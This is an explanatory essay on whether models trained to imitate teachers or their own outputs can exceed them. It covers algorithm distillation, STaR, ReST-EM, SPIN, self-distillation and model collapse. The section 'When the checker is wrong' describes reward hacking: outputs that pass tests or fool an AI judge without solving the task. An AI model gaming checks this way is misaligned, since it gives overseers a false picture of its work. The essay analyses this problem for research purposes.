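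The student learned with less experience than its teacher, but the teacher ended up slightly better. Part of the student's speed came from how its training records were made. In Dark Room, a hundred copies of the teacher played in parallel and pooled what they learned. The student imitated the record of one copy, so it saw fast progress for the number of attempts in that record. In another test, the teacher ran as a single copy and only every tenth attempt was kept. A student trained on this record sees ten attempts' worth of progress between one attempt and the next, and learns to improve at that pace. But *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) warns that learning becomes unstable when the records are too sparse.

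Critics doubted that the student had learned how to learn. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Dark Room tasks differ only in which of 81 squares holds the goal. The student can simply wander until the record contains a success, then go back to the same square. The same explanation covers the student that learned from experts. Every attempt in its data succeeded, so it saw no examples of trying a different square after a failure.

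Byrnes made a similar point with a video game. Suppose a friend needs twenty tries over an hour to beat a boss, mostly because she has to find its weak point. You watch her, then beat it on your second try. You learned faster than she did, but you learned only how to beat that boss.

The experiment's details fit the sceptics' reading fairly well. The student needed a record of only two to four attempts to do nearly as well as possible. In the version where it has to find a key and then a door, an attempt lasts 50 steps, so the record covered at most 200 steps of a 50,000-step test. Anything the student discovered would drop out of the record unless it did it again. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of this version's 6,561 combinations of key and door, so the student hadn't memorised the answers, but going back to where the rewards were works for every combination.

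Another of Laskin and colleagues' tests is harder to explain away. In a *bandit* task, an agent has 100 pulls to divide among ten levers with unknown average payoffs. The teacher was UCB (Upper Confidence Bound), an algorithm that adds a bonus to each lever's average payoff so far and pulls the lever with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus is √(ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number on that lever. After 50 pulls, a lever averaging 0.7 over 40 pulls scores 1.01, while one averaging 0.5 over two pulls scores 1.90, so UCB tries the second lever again.

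The good levers were nearly always odd-numbered during training and nearly always even-numbered in the test, yet Laskin and colleagues found that the student did almost as well as UCB. It must have learned something about exploring, because a habit of favouring odd levers would have failed. But UCB is easy to copy. It tracks only an average and a count for each of the ten levers, which a transformer can work out from the record in a single pass. AlphaZero stores what it has learned in millions of weights, and the bandit result is no evidence that a frozen network could keep track of those.

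### Newer students and their teachers

In work from 2025 and 2026, the teacher still limits the student. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports that students inherit the suboptimal behaviour of the algorithms they imitate, mainly because those algorithms improve in small steps. The paper's remedy is to let the student simulate the outcomes of its actions before choosing one. Like search in Go, this gives the student a basis for its choices besides the teacher's example.

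Ma and colleagues work on memory. Their student keeps a detailed record of its recent steps, and when the record is full, a second network compresses it into a short list of numbers. The updated memory blends the old summary with the new one, in proportions that the network has learned to choose. The summary passes from one stretch of experience to the next without being put into words, so it avoids the limit on how much information a model's notes can carry. Byrnes had considered memories of this general kind. He granted that a large enough one could in principle imitate changing weights, but he strongly doubted that any training process would produce one that did.

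The researchers tested the memory on a bandit task with 50 pulls, then a stretch of meaningless steps, then 50 more pulls. In training, the interruption lasted 50 steps. A student with the same short record but no summary forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. Ma and colleagues' student consistently matched UCB even when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, while a student that could read a long record directly got much worse. The summary improved the student's memory, but the student still made only 100 useful pulls, as in training, and it equalled its teacher without beating it. On the key-and-door task, it earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation but less than methods that had received optimal actions or target scores. Ma and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the poor play of the program it learned from.

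The record also has to show real learning. Researchers can imitate a learning history more easily by adding random errors to a finished expert's actions. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this on a version of Dark Room with safety costs, and the student failed to generalise to situations unlike those in training. The paper attributes this failure to the artificial histories, which don't reflect how a learner improves. This result comes from only one environment, but it is consistent with *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey that treats the choice of histories as the critical design decision. According to the survey, the training data can push a model towards memorising, towards identifying which familiar task it faces, or towards really learning from context.

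None of these students improved past the point its teacher had reached. In many of the experiments they had no chance to, because the teacher trained until it stopped improving. To avoid this, Byrnes suggested cutting off the recordings well before the teacher finishes learning and checking whether the student keeps improving as the teacher would have. He proposed this test after a commenter cited a paper as a counterexample, in which a student's scores rose far above the part of its teacher's curve shown in a chart. The commenter later conceded that the student had probably trained on later and better play that the chart left out. Byrnes also said that none of the four students whose learning curves he saw in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* did better than the teacher in its own context window.

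The closest thing to a success is a very small experiment in which another commenter trained a network to imitate UCB over 50 pulls and reported that it kept learning usefully up to the hundredth. A copied learning rule can therefore keep working for twice as long as any example in its training data. But UCB applies one short formula at every step, so getting from 50 pulls to 100 is little evidence that an imitator could get from Elo 2500 to Elo 3500.

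Wyeth's idea of a system that has learned to change its own weights also has some experimental support. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* describes "self-referential" neural networks that learn their own method of learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. But the training rewarded them for performing well on both the old and the new tasks, not for resembling a teacher. Their learning method therefore came from a measure of success, which Wyeth hopes to replace with human behaviour.

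## Language models trained on their own best answers

A frozen copy of a learner can improve only as far as its records have taught it to. One simple way to go further is to keep training a model on its own successes. This is *self-imitation*: behaviour cloning in which the teacher is an earlier version of the student. For a language model, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a set.
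2. A checker accepts some answers and rejects the others. It could be an answer key, or a set of unit tests that run a program and compare its output with the right result.
3. Supervised training makes the accepted answers more probable.
4. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

Training a language model on its own best answers is similar to expert iteration in Go, except that the language model copies only answers it could already write, while the Go network copies moves that a search has improved.

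*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on gwern's website, argues that a model can learn from text it wrote itself because selecting the best outputs adds information. A random output may be worthless as training data, but picking the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits of information that the model didn't supply.

### The old policy times the chance of acceptance

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive the effect of one round for a version of the loop called ReST-EM. Each answer appears in the filtered data in proportion to how often the old model wrote it and how likely the checker was to accept it. A student that imitates this data perfectly therefore has

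new probability = old probability × chance of acceptance ÷ average chance of acceptance,

where the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model has two strategies for a type of problem. It uses strategy A for 20% of its answers, and 60% of those are correct. It uses strategy B for the other 80%, and 30% of those are correct. Out of 100 answers, a perfect checker accepts 12 that used A and 24 that used B, so A's share of the training data is 12/36, or 33%.

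| Rounds of training | Share of A | Share of B | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 36% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 54% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The checker accepts A twice as often as B, so the ratio of A to B doubles every round, from 1:4 at the start to 4:1 after four rounds. Each round raises the average success rate by the variance of the strategies' success rates divided by their average. In the first round that is 0.0144/0.36, or 4 percentage points. Once the model uses only A, the variance is zero and improvement stops.

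A strategy C that succeeds 90% of the time but starts with a share of zero never appears, however many rounds we run, because zero times 0.9 is zero. The loop only changes the shares of strategies the model already uses, so it raises the model's success rate above its original average and toward that of its best strategy. If A is better for some problems and B for others, and the model can tell which is which, the same rule applies to each kind of problem separately. The limit is then the success rate the model would have if it used its best strategy for each kind of problem.

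If C started with a share of one in a million, it would overtake A after 31 rounds of training on unlimited samples. But with 10,000 samples per round, there is a 99% chance that C doesn't appear in the first round and is therefore missing from the training data.

The table shows success on new problems. On the training problems, the model could memorise the accepted answers, so one round would be enough for it to correctly answer every problem it had solved at least once. Only the strategy carries over to a new problem, and it may not work there.

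### How a missing strategy gets in

C can get in by accident, if a random action happens to succeed. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) showed how a game-playing program can build on such accidents. The program stores its past games and compares the score that followed each action with the score it had expected at that point. It imitates the action only if the score was higher than expected, and gives it more weight the larger the difference. If it expected 40 points, an action followed by 100 points gets a weight of 60, and an action followed by 30 points gets a weight of zero.

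In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to pick up a key before opening a door. A standard reinforcement learning program often got the key by luck but didn't learn to do it reliably. With self-imitation added, the program quickly learned to get the key, which gave it a fair chance of then opening the door by luck. A program can therefore learn a long strategy one lucky step at a time, if the score rewards the steps along the way.

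Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the program's median score from 96.1% of human level to 138.7%. It beat human experts in 29 games, up from 23, without any human play to copy. But it scored zero on *Venture*, because it never earned a point during training and so had no success to imitate. A program that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations scored 1,400. The *Venture* result is a real example of strategy C. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes self-imitation as "passive exploration", which fits this result.

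Early successes can also prevent later ones. Oh and colleagues built a small test world with two apples near the start and a treasure behind a locked door. Many programs learned to collect only the apples. The one that consistently learned to collect everything combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting rarely seen squares.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning. Starting from a few worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning on thousands of problems, and STaR kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. Each round retrained the original GPT-J on the latest collection.

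Sampling at a higher temperature makes rare strategies more likely. If the choice of strategy were a single token and C had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a temperature of 2 would raise that to about 1 in 135. But it would also produce more nonsense, some of which ends in the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently led to worse models than their usual low setting. In arithmetic, the model's written working became meaningless.

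**Generalisation from other problems.** The rule treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a strategy that succeeds on one can become more likely on another. Before this training, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit additions right. Without hints, it mostly learned to add longer numbers only after it could add shorter ones. In a later experiment with hints, it solved many nine- and ten-digit additions, although it had never trained on numbers that long.

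**Hints.** Without hints, the loop stopped once the model could no longer solve any new training problems, because problems it always failed added nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked it to write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint from the training data, as if the model had found the answer unaided. Reasoning that the model is very unlikely to write from the question alone can be quite likely when it also sees the answer. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from less than 1% to 32%.

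Giving a hint requires a known answer, so this method can find new ways to reach known results but doesn't work on questions that nobody has answered.

### Where the early gains levelled off

These experiments are old, and their models were weak by current standards. They are still useful because the loop was simple enough to show what each part contributed.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained to give answers directly. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger. People score 89%, well above STaR. Crowdworkers preferred STaR's explanations to ones people had written, but Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to get good explanations from people.

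Hints helped less on grade-school mathematics, where they raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The final training set covered less than 29% of the problems, even with hints. The loop works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get it started even on arithmetic.

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, a model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by about 6 percentage points for both model sizes they report.

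Most of the improvement came in the first round. On mathematics, the largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On programming, a second round made the results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, which suggests that the models were increasingly memorizing answers rather than learning strategies they could use on other problems.

Collecting three times as many solutions in a single round gave 40.3%, less than two ordinary rounds did. This follows from the rule, because extra samples from the same model don't change the expected share of each strategy, while another round multiplies the shares again.

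Singh and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on about 5,000 problems, one using a single human-written solution per problem and the other using a single correct solution the model had written itself. The second copy did better. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write. Christiano's argument for demonstrating by remote control was similar. The result shows that training a model on its own solutions can work better than training it on human ones, but not that the model had become better than the people who wrote the human solutions.

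### Self-distillation in 2026

Training a model on the outputs or probabilities of a copy of itself is called *self-distillation*. A popular version builds on STaR's use of hints. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how the model writes an answer without a hint, while a copy given a hint, such as a worked solution, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training then reduces the KL divergence from the copy to the model. This corrects the model token by token, whereas STaR only accepts or rejects entire answers.

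The results so far are mixed. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that the standard method produced no lasting gain over the starting model when the teacher, student and test all used extended reasoning, or when none of them did. Gains could come from pairing a teacher that reasoned at length with a student that didn't, even without a supplied solution. This resembles the Go network learning from its own search, because the student copies the results of extra computation.

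According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, the same hints can help ordinary chat models but harm models trained to reason at length. The review links this harm to the imitation gap seen in the poisoned doors task. A teacher that knows the answer has little need to test an approach and abandon it, so a student that copies the teacher's confidence may lose habits it needs when it isn't given the answer.

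More surprisingly, models can improve by training on their own answers even when nobody has checked them. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained the model on the rest, right or wrong. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model, improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on the LiveCodeBench programming test. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

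By the rule above, a loop that accepts everything should change nothing if the model is imitating its usual output. Here the training samples differed from that output, because the researchers changed the temperature and usually also *truncated* the choices, discarding the least probable tokens at each step. These sampling settings acted as a crude filter that favoured tokens to which the model already gave a high probability, without testing whether the program worked.

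Zhang and colleagues call a position in code a *lock* if only one token or very few will do, such as a variable name that the program has to repeat exactly. They call it a *fork* if several continuations are reasonable, such as the choice between a loop and a recursive function. Sampling at a low temperature reduces errors at locks but removes useful variety at forks, while a high temperature keeps that variety but allows more errors at locks. Training on truncated samples can make the model more certain at locks while leaving it several options at forks.

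Small gains in accuracy at the locks compound. In a program with 50 locks, raising the model's accuracy at each from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of getting them all right from 61% to 95%.

Adjusting the original model's temperature without training never raised its score above 43.5%, so training improved the model in a way that changing the temperature alone couldn't. In an extreme test, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, which removes unlikely tokens, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. A model trained on these outputs still scored 48.1%, provided that truncation was used during the test.

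The student was clearly far better than the text it learned from, but this is still reweighting, because the original model already had the knowledge and the new settings made it easier to use. Some of the gain may also come from the choice of settings, since the researchers compared many on the same benchmark. But the student improved by 8.5 points on an older set of problems, so that choice is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

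Another approach replaces the checker with agreement among the model's own solutions. In *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare how several solutions would each change the model's predictions, keep the changes that point in the same direction, and limit their size. An incorrect solution can still contribute a useful step. Errors that the solutions share should survive, as with the vote among weak chess players.

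### SPIN, a form of self-play that keeps the ceiling

Self-play let Go programs surpass people, but a method can use self-play and still be limited to human performance. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, in which a model competes with its previous version. The old version writes answers to prompts from a training set. The new version learns to tell these answers from the ones in the training set, which makes it more likely to produce the set's answers and less likely to produce the old version's. It then becomes the old version for the next round.

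In theory, each round produces

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability in the data ÷ old probability)^(1/λ),

where λ controls how far the model moves. The model stops changing when its distribution equals that of the data, which is also the target of ordinary behaviour cloning.

After two rounds of filtering, the model in the earlier example used A and B equally and succeeded 45% of the time. If the human data contains 20% A and 80% B, and λ is 2, one round of SPIN reduces this model's share of A from 50% to 33% and its overall success to 40%. A second round lowers success to about 38%, and further rounds bring it closer to the human average of 36%. The filtered loop trains the model on answers that pass the checker, whereas SPIN trains it to match the human data, so SPIN removes improvements on that data as if they were errors.

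SPIN improved real models because they started below this ceiling. A model with 7 billion parameters had already trained on a set of conversations, but its answers still weren't as good as the ones in the set. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two only about 1 combined. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target written by humans imposes a ceiling. But the conversations in their experiment came from OpenAI's models, so the immediate ceiling was the quality of another AI's answers.

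### When the checker is wrong

The loop multiplies each strategy's share by its chance of acceptance, whether or not the accepted answers are right. Suppose the model also has a strategy D, which is correct only 10% of the time but passes the checker 80% of the time. D might be to write convincing explanations, or programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. D starts with a share of 1%, A with 20% and B with 79%.

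| Rounds of training | Share of D | Accepted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 36% |
| 5 | 16% | 60% | 49% |
| 10 | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| 20 | 94% | 79% | 13% |

The model improves for the first five rounds because A replaces B faster than D grows. After that it gets worse, but the checker's acceptance rate keeps rising, so someone watching only that rate would see no reason to stop training.

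A checker that rejects correct answers does less harm if it does so at random. If it rejects a random half of all correct answers, every strategy's chance of acceptance halves and its share of the accepted answers stays the same, so the only harm is wasted samples. But if it rejects correct answers because they look unfamiliar, it can keep C out of the training data even after the model has produced it by chance.

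Wrongly accepted answers do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem 2% of the time, 71% of them are wrong. The model most needs new strategies on hard problems like the second, and taking more samples doesn't change the proportion of wrong answers among those accepted.

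Bad reasoning can pass an answer key that checks only the final answer. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right one time in five, so STaR sometimes trained the model on bad reasoning. Some of the model's explanations just asserted that the question implied the answer. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint makes the problem worse, because it can work towards an answer it already has. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM after early tests with them produced many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning.

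Luck can also make a checker that uses scores favor the worse move. Suppose a safe move always earns 50 points, and a gamble earns 100 points 30% of the time and otherwise nothing. The safe move averages 50 points and the gamble 30. But if the Atari program's estimated score is 45 points, its imitation step gives the safe move a weight of 5 and the gamble an average weight of 0.3 × 55 = 16.5. Oh and colleagues justify ignoring bad results only for games without randomness, and their program also used ordinary reinforcement learning, which does count bad results.

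Some recent methods rely on the model's own judgement. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) lists earlier work that used a model's critiques or its confidence as the training signal. A model with a mistaken belief may approve answers that follow from it. Zhang and colleagues note that training on majority votes or low uncertainty has shown early promise but tends to collapse if it continues for long.

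*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tests the effect of a stricter checker on models that write computer games. Many projects use another AI model to score such games, but these scores are easy to inflate. On one benchmark, an agent raised the AI judge's art score 1.8-fold by replacing coloured placeholders with real images, without changing the game's code. In this study, a game was accepted only if it passed a fixed test that ran the code. With a strict version of the test, the gains built up from round to round, and the model beat one that had only supervised training on all 25 new tasks. Eight samples with the strict test helped more than 32 with a looser one.

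## An artist who copies a teacher and then her own work

A language model that trains on its own accepted answers is a little like an artist who learns from her own paintings. Suppose a student called Clara joins a painter's studio and copies his pictures until buyers can't tell hers from his. Her copies are never exact, and sometimes she likes an accident, such as a warmer shadow, and paints it again on purpose. After a few years she stops looking at his pictures and works mainly from her own recent ones. After twenty years nobody mistakes her work for his, although each year's pictures look much like the previous year's.

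| The artist | The model |
|---|---|
| copies the master's pictures | **Data:** behaviour cloning on a teacher's recorded work |
| makes small departures from them | **Variation:** random sampling, which produces some unusual outputs |
| keeps the departures she likes | **Selection:** a checker accepts some outputs and rejects others |
| learns mainly from her own recent pictures | **Retraining:** supervised training on the accepted outputs, round after round |

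This is only an illustration, but writers on AI art have made similar comparisons about the early stages. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) compares supervised learning to a student who practises the masters' techniques until she can paint new work in a similar style. *Training AIs to Make Art*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, adds that an artist's work may become distinctive over time. Neither describes an artist learning from her own pictures, the stage that matters most for the imitation ceiling. Once Clara copies her own work instead of the master's, her target changes whenever her work does.

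### How small steps add up

Suppose we measure Clara's style on a single scale, such as the warmth of her shadows. In each round, her pictures follow a bell curve around an average, and the *standard deviation* measures how widely they spread. Each round moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged.

The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal spread is half the square of the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Each round moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations, so its divergence from the round before is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats. After 50 rounds the average has moved 50 times as far, or 5 standard deviations, but the divergence from the starting point is 5²/2 = 12.5 nats, which is 2,500 times that of a single round.

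The last column of the table gives the chance that an expert who knows both styles can tell from one picture whether it belongs to the original style or the later one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Rounds | Distance from the original (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 84% |
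| 50 | 5 | 12.5 | 99.4% |

By round 50, half of Clara's pictures have shadows so warm that the master would paint shadows that warm in only about one of every 3.5 million pictures. Each round only changes how often she does things she already does, but she ends up with a style that would not appear in any realistic number of the master's pictures.

The ceiling argument applies to every round. The total variation distance between consecutive rounds is 0.04, so if pictures are scored from 0 to 100, her average score can change by at most 4 points in a round. The distance between the first style and the fiftieth is 0.99, so her average could rise or fall by up to 99 points between them.

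Steps add up this fast only if they keep going in the same direction. If each step is equally likely to make the shadows warmer or colder, the expected divergence after 50 rounds is 0.25 nats, and it takes 2,500 rounds to reach 12.5 nats. Even mild selection can keep the direction steady. If Clara throws out the 5% of pictures with the coldest shadows, the average of the rest is about 0.11 standard deviations warmer.

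But throwing pictures out also makes the spread of the remaining pictures 10% smaller. If Clara fits a new bell curve to them each round and adds no experiments of her own, her steps shrink along with the spread. Her average never gets more than about 1.1 of the original standard deviations from the master's, however long she continues. To get to 5, she has to keep trying things that go beyond her last round of pictures.

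### Copying without choosing

A student who never selects anything can still drift. Cognitive scientists study this as *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain of learners ends up.

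Griffiths and Kalish's learners each have a *prior*, the probability they give each possible language before hearing any of it. A learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with what she hears, picks a language at random according to the resulting probabilities, and speaks it to the next learner in the chain. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whichever language started the chain.

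Suppose there are only two styles of painting, warm and cold, and nine in ten of a painter's pictures match the painter's style. Each student sees one picture by the previous student and, before seeing it, thinks there is a 70% chance that the style is warm. If the master's style is cold, the first student adopts the warm style 28% of the time, the fifth 65%, and the tenth almost 70%. If the master's style is warm, the figure falls from 100% to the same 70%. If each student sees more pictures, the change is slower but still ends at 70%.

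The students lean towards warm pictures whether or not those are better, so this drift isn't progress. The chain of copying replaces what the master knew with what the students were already inclined to believe.

The result is different if each student always chooses the style she considers most probable. With a 70% prior for warm, each student follows whichever picture she saw, and the chain spends half its time in each style. With a 95% prior, one cold picture isn't enough to change any student's choice, so every student paints warm. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome for learners who choose this way depends on both the prior and how much information passes between generations.

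*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults passed an artificial language from one person to the next. Each person had only a weak tendency to remove unpredictable variation, but the effects accumulated and the variation gradually disappeared.

Chains can also create useful structure. According to *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, languages in many computer simulations become compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase is built from the meanings of its parts. This happens when each learner hears only a small part of the language, because regular patterns are more likely to be passed on intact than a long list of exceptions. So chains do involve some selection, but it favours what is easy to learn, which may have little to do with a score we care about.

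*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* applies the comparison to machine learning, with a model in place of a learner's hypothesis and rounds of training in place of generations. A neural network usually has no explicit prior, but its design and earlier training make some patterns easier to learn than others.

### Model collapse

Chance can remove things from a chain of learners even when the learners have no leanings. Suppose 1% of the master's pictures include a kingfisher. A student who studies 100 of them, chosen at random, has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no kingfisher. If she sees none and imitates exactly what she saw, she never paints one, and neither does anyone who learns only from her.

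If each student paints 100 pictures for the next, the kingfisher has disappeared about 73% of the time after five rounds and 84% after ten. It can also spread by luck. In the long run it appears in every picture or in none, and the chance that it ends up in every picture is 1%, its original share. Studying 458 pictures instead of 100 would have cut the risk of losing it in the first round to 1%.

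*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of decline *model collapse*. The model first loses rare cases, and later its outputs have little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The paper proves that sampling alone is enough to cause this, as with the kingfisher. It also shows that if each round fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous round's curve, the spread shrinks to zero while the curve drifts away from the original. Networks that can't represent the data exactly, and training that doesn't find the best fit, can add further errors.

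They tested a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, training each generation on text produced by the one before. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28 when training kept none of the original text. When each round included 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

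The experiment didn't isolate the effect of chance, because the researchers generated text with *beam search*, which looks for highly probable continuations. This made the training text less varied than ordinary samples, as if Clara had kept only her most typical pictures.

### Keeping the old pictures

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that earlier studies had mostly thrown away the old data after each round. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, errors on the original kind of story increased from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell.

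They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If all the data are kept, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much error as the first. After 50 rounds, the total error is 50 times the first round's if data are replaced and at most 1.63 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, the total never exceeds 1.65 times, however many rounds there are. If the dataset grows each round but no real data are kept, the total after 50 rounds is about 4.5 times the first round's error.

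Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Later models still produced both men and women but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also points out that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

Keeping old data also slows deliberate change. If Clara gave equal weight to every picture, the master's and her own, and painted the same number each round, the steps that took her 5 standard deviations from the master's style would take her only 0.35. She would be much less likely to forget the kingfisher, but her style would stay close to the master's.

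Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word when errors keep growing from round to round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it when errors are much larger than they would be with the same amount of natural data. A model whose errors rise and then level off could have collapsed by the second definition but not the first.

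Recent work treats collapse as conditional. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it inevitable if training uses only synthetic data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says that repeated training on synthetic data doesn't by itself determine whether a model collapses, because stability also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the size of the dataset changes.

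Selecting the better outputs is another defence. In *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, Gwern (2022) argued that people mostly share the AI images they like, so the images that reach the internet have already been filtered. He also argued that old pictures remain available, and that a model can learn a consistent mistake as one more style, which it needn't use unless someone asks for it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

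These defences are least certain to work on text gathered from the open web. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the usual remedies assume that someone controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels for it. Gwern's filter also depends on what people choose to share, and they may share a picture because it is funny or shocking.

### When selection makes things worse

Selection can cause collapse even when training keeps all the old data. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study a checker that always keeps the samples closest to one ideal. They prove that when the data follow a bell curve, the average moves to the ideal and the variance shrinks to zero. Keeping the old data slows this, because the variance then falls as a power of the number of rounds. If it fell as the inverse square root, for example, reducing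 it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many rounds.

Qiao and colleagues are mainly concerned about checking synthetic data against a reference that covers only part of the world. For example, a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own patients might throw out conditions that are common elsewhere. The researchers found that a reference combining information from several institutions, without sharing the raw data, reduced the loss of variety.

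If the ideal is the best possible outcome, reaching it is progress, and the lost variety may not matter. But if the ideal is slightly wrong, the model has few alternatives left from which to find something better.

The closest experiment to Clara's later career is in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, gushing tone, then trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs.

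With ordinary supervised training, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In one set of tests where the models wrote documents, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the outcome. In two setups, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished when it had trained on 26. With enough data, a trait could last for at least 20 rounds without growing.

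Training on preferences had a different effect. In each round, the researchers started from the latest model's weights and trained the model to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. When each round started from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared. Clara's work would likewise change most if she both preferred her latest pictures to the master's and built on the habits she already had.

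This is good evidence that repetition alone doesn't usually move a model far from its starting point, but that repeated preference in one direction can. It is also a clear case of drift without progress, because the training included no test of whether the stronger trait improved the answers. In several runs the answers became short and repetitive, and one supervised model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. Such drift matters for safety proposals that rely on an AI staying close to human behaviour.

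### A style of their own, or the same style

Shared habits and flaws can make AI-generated pictures recognisable without making them original. The Economist argued in *Art made by artificial intelligence is developing a style of its own* (2023) that image models magnify what is in their training data. Gwern mentions programs that detect AI-generated faces with high confidence, using traces such as odd reflections in the eyes.

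More recent evidence suggests that language models' creative answers are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave creative tasks to 68 models that 12 providers had released between March 2023 and July 2026. In one task, the models had to come up with original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. Another set of tasks consisted of 100 open-ended requests from real users.

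The researchers turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between responses from different providers' models. On the everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that a few large model families weren't causing the decline, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections of models, and the distance trended downward every time.

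Patel and colleagues conclude that models may be becoming less creative, but they found only that the models' answers are more similar. Each model could be producing better ideas than before while the group produces a narrower range of them. They cite an earlier study in which writers with access to AI ideas wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike.

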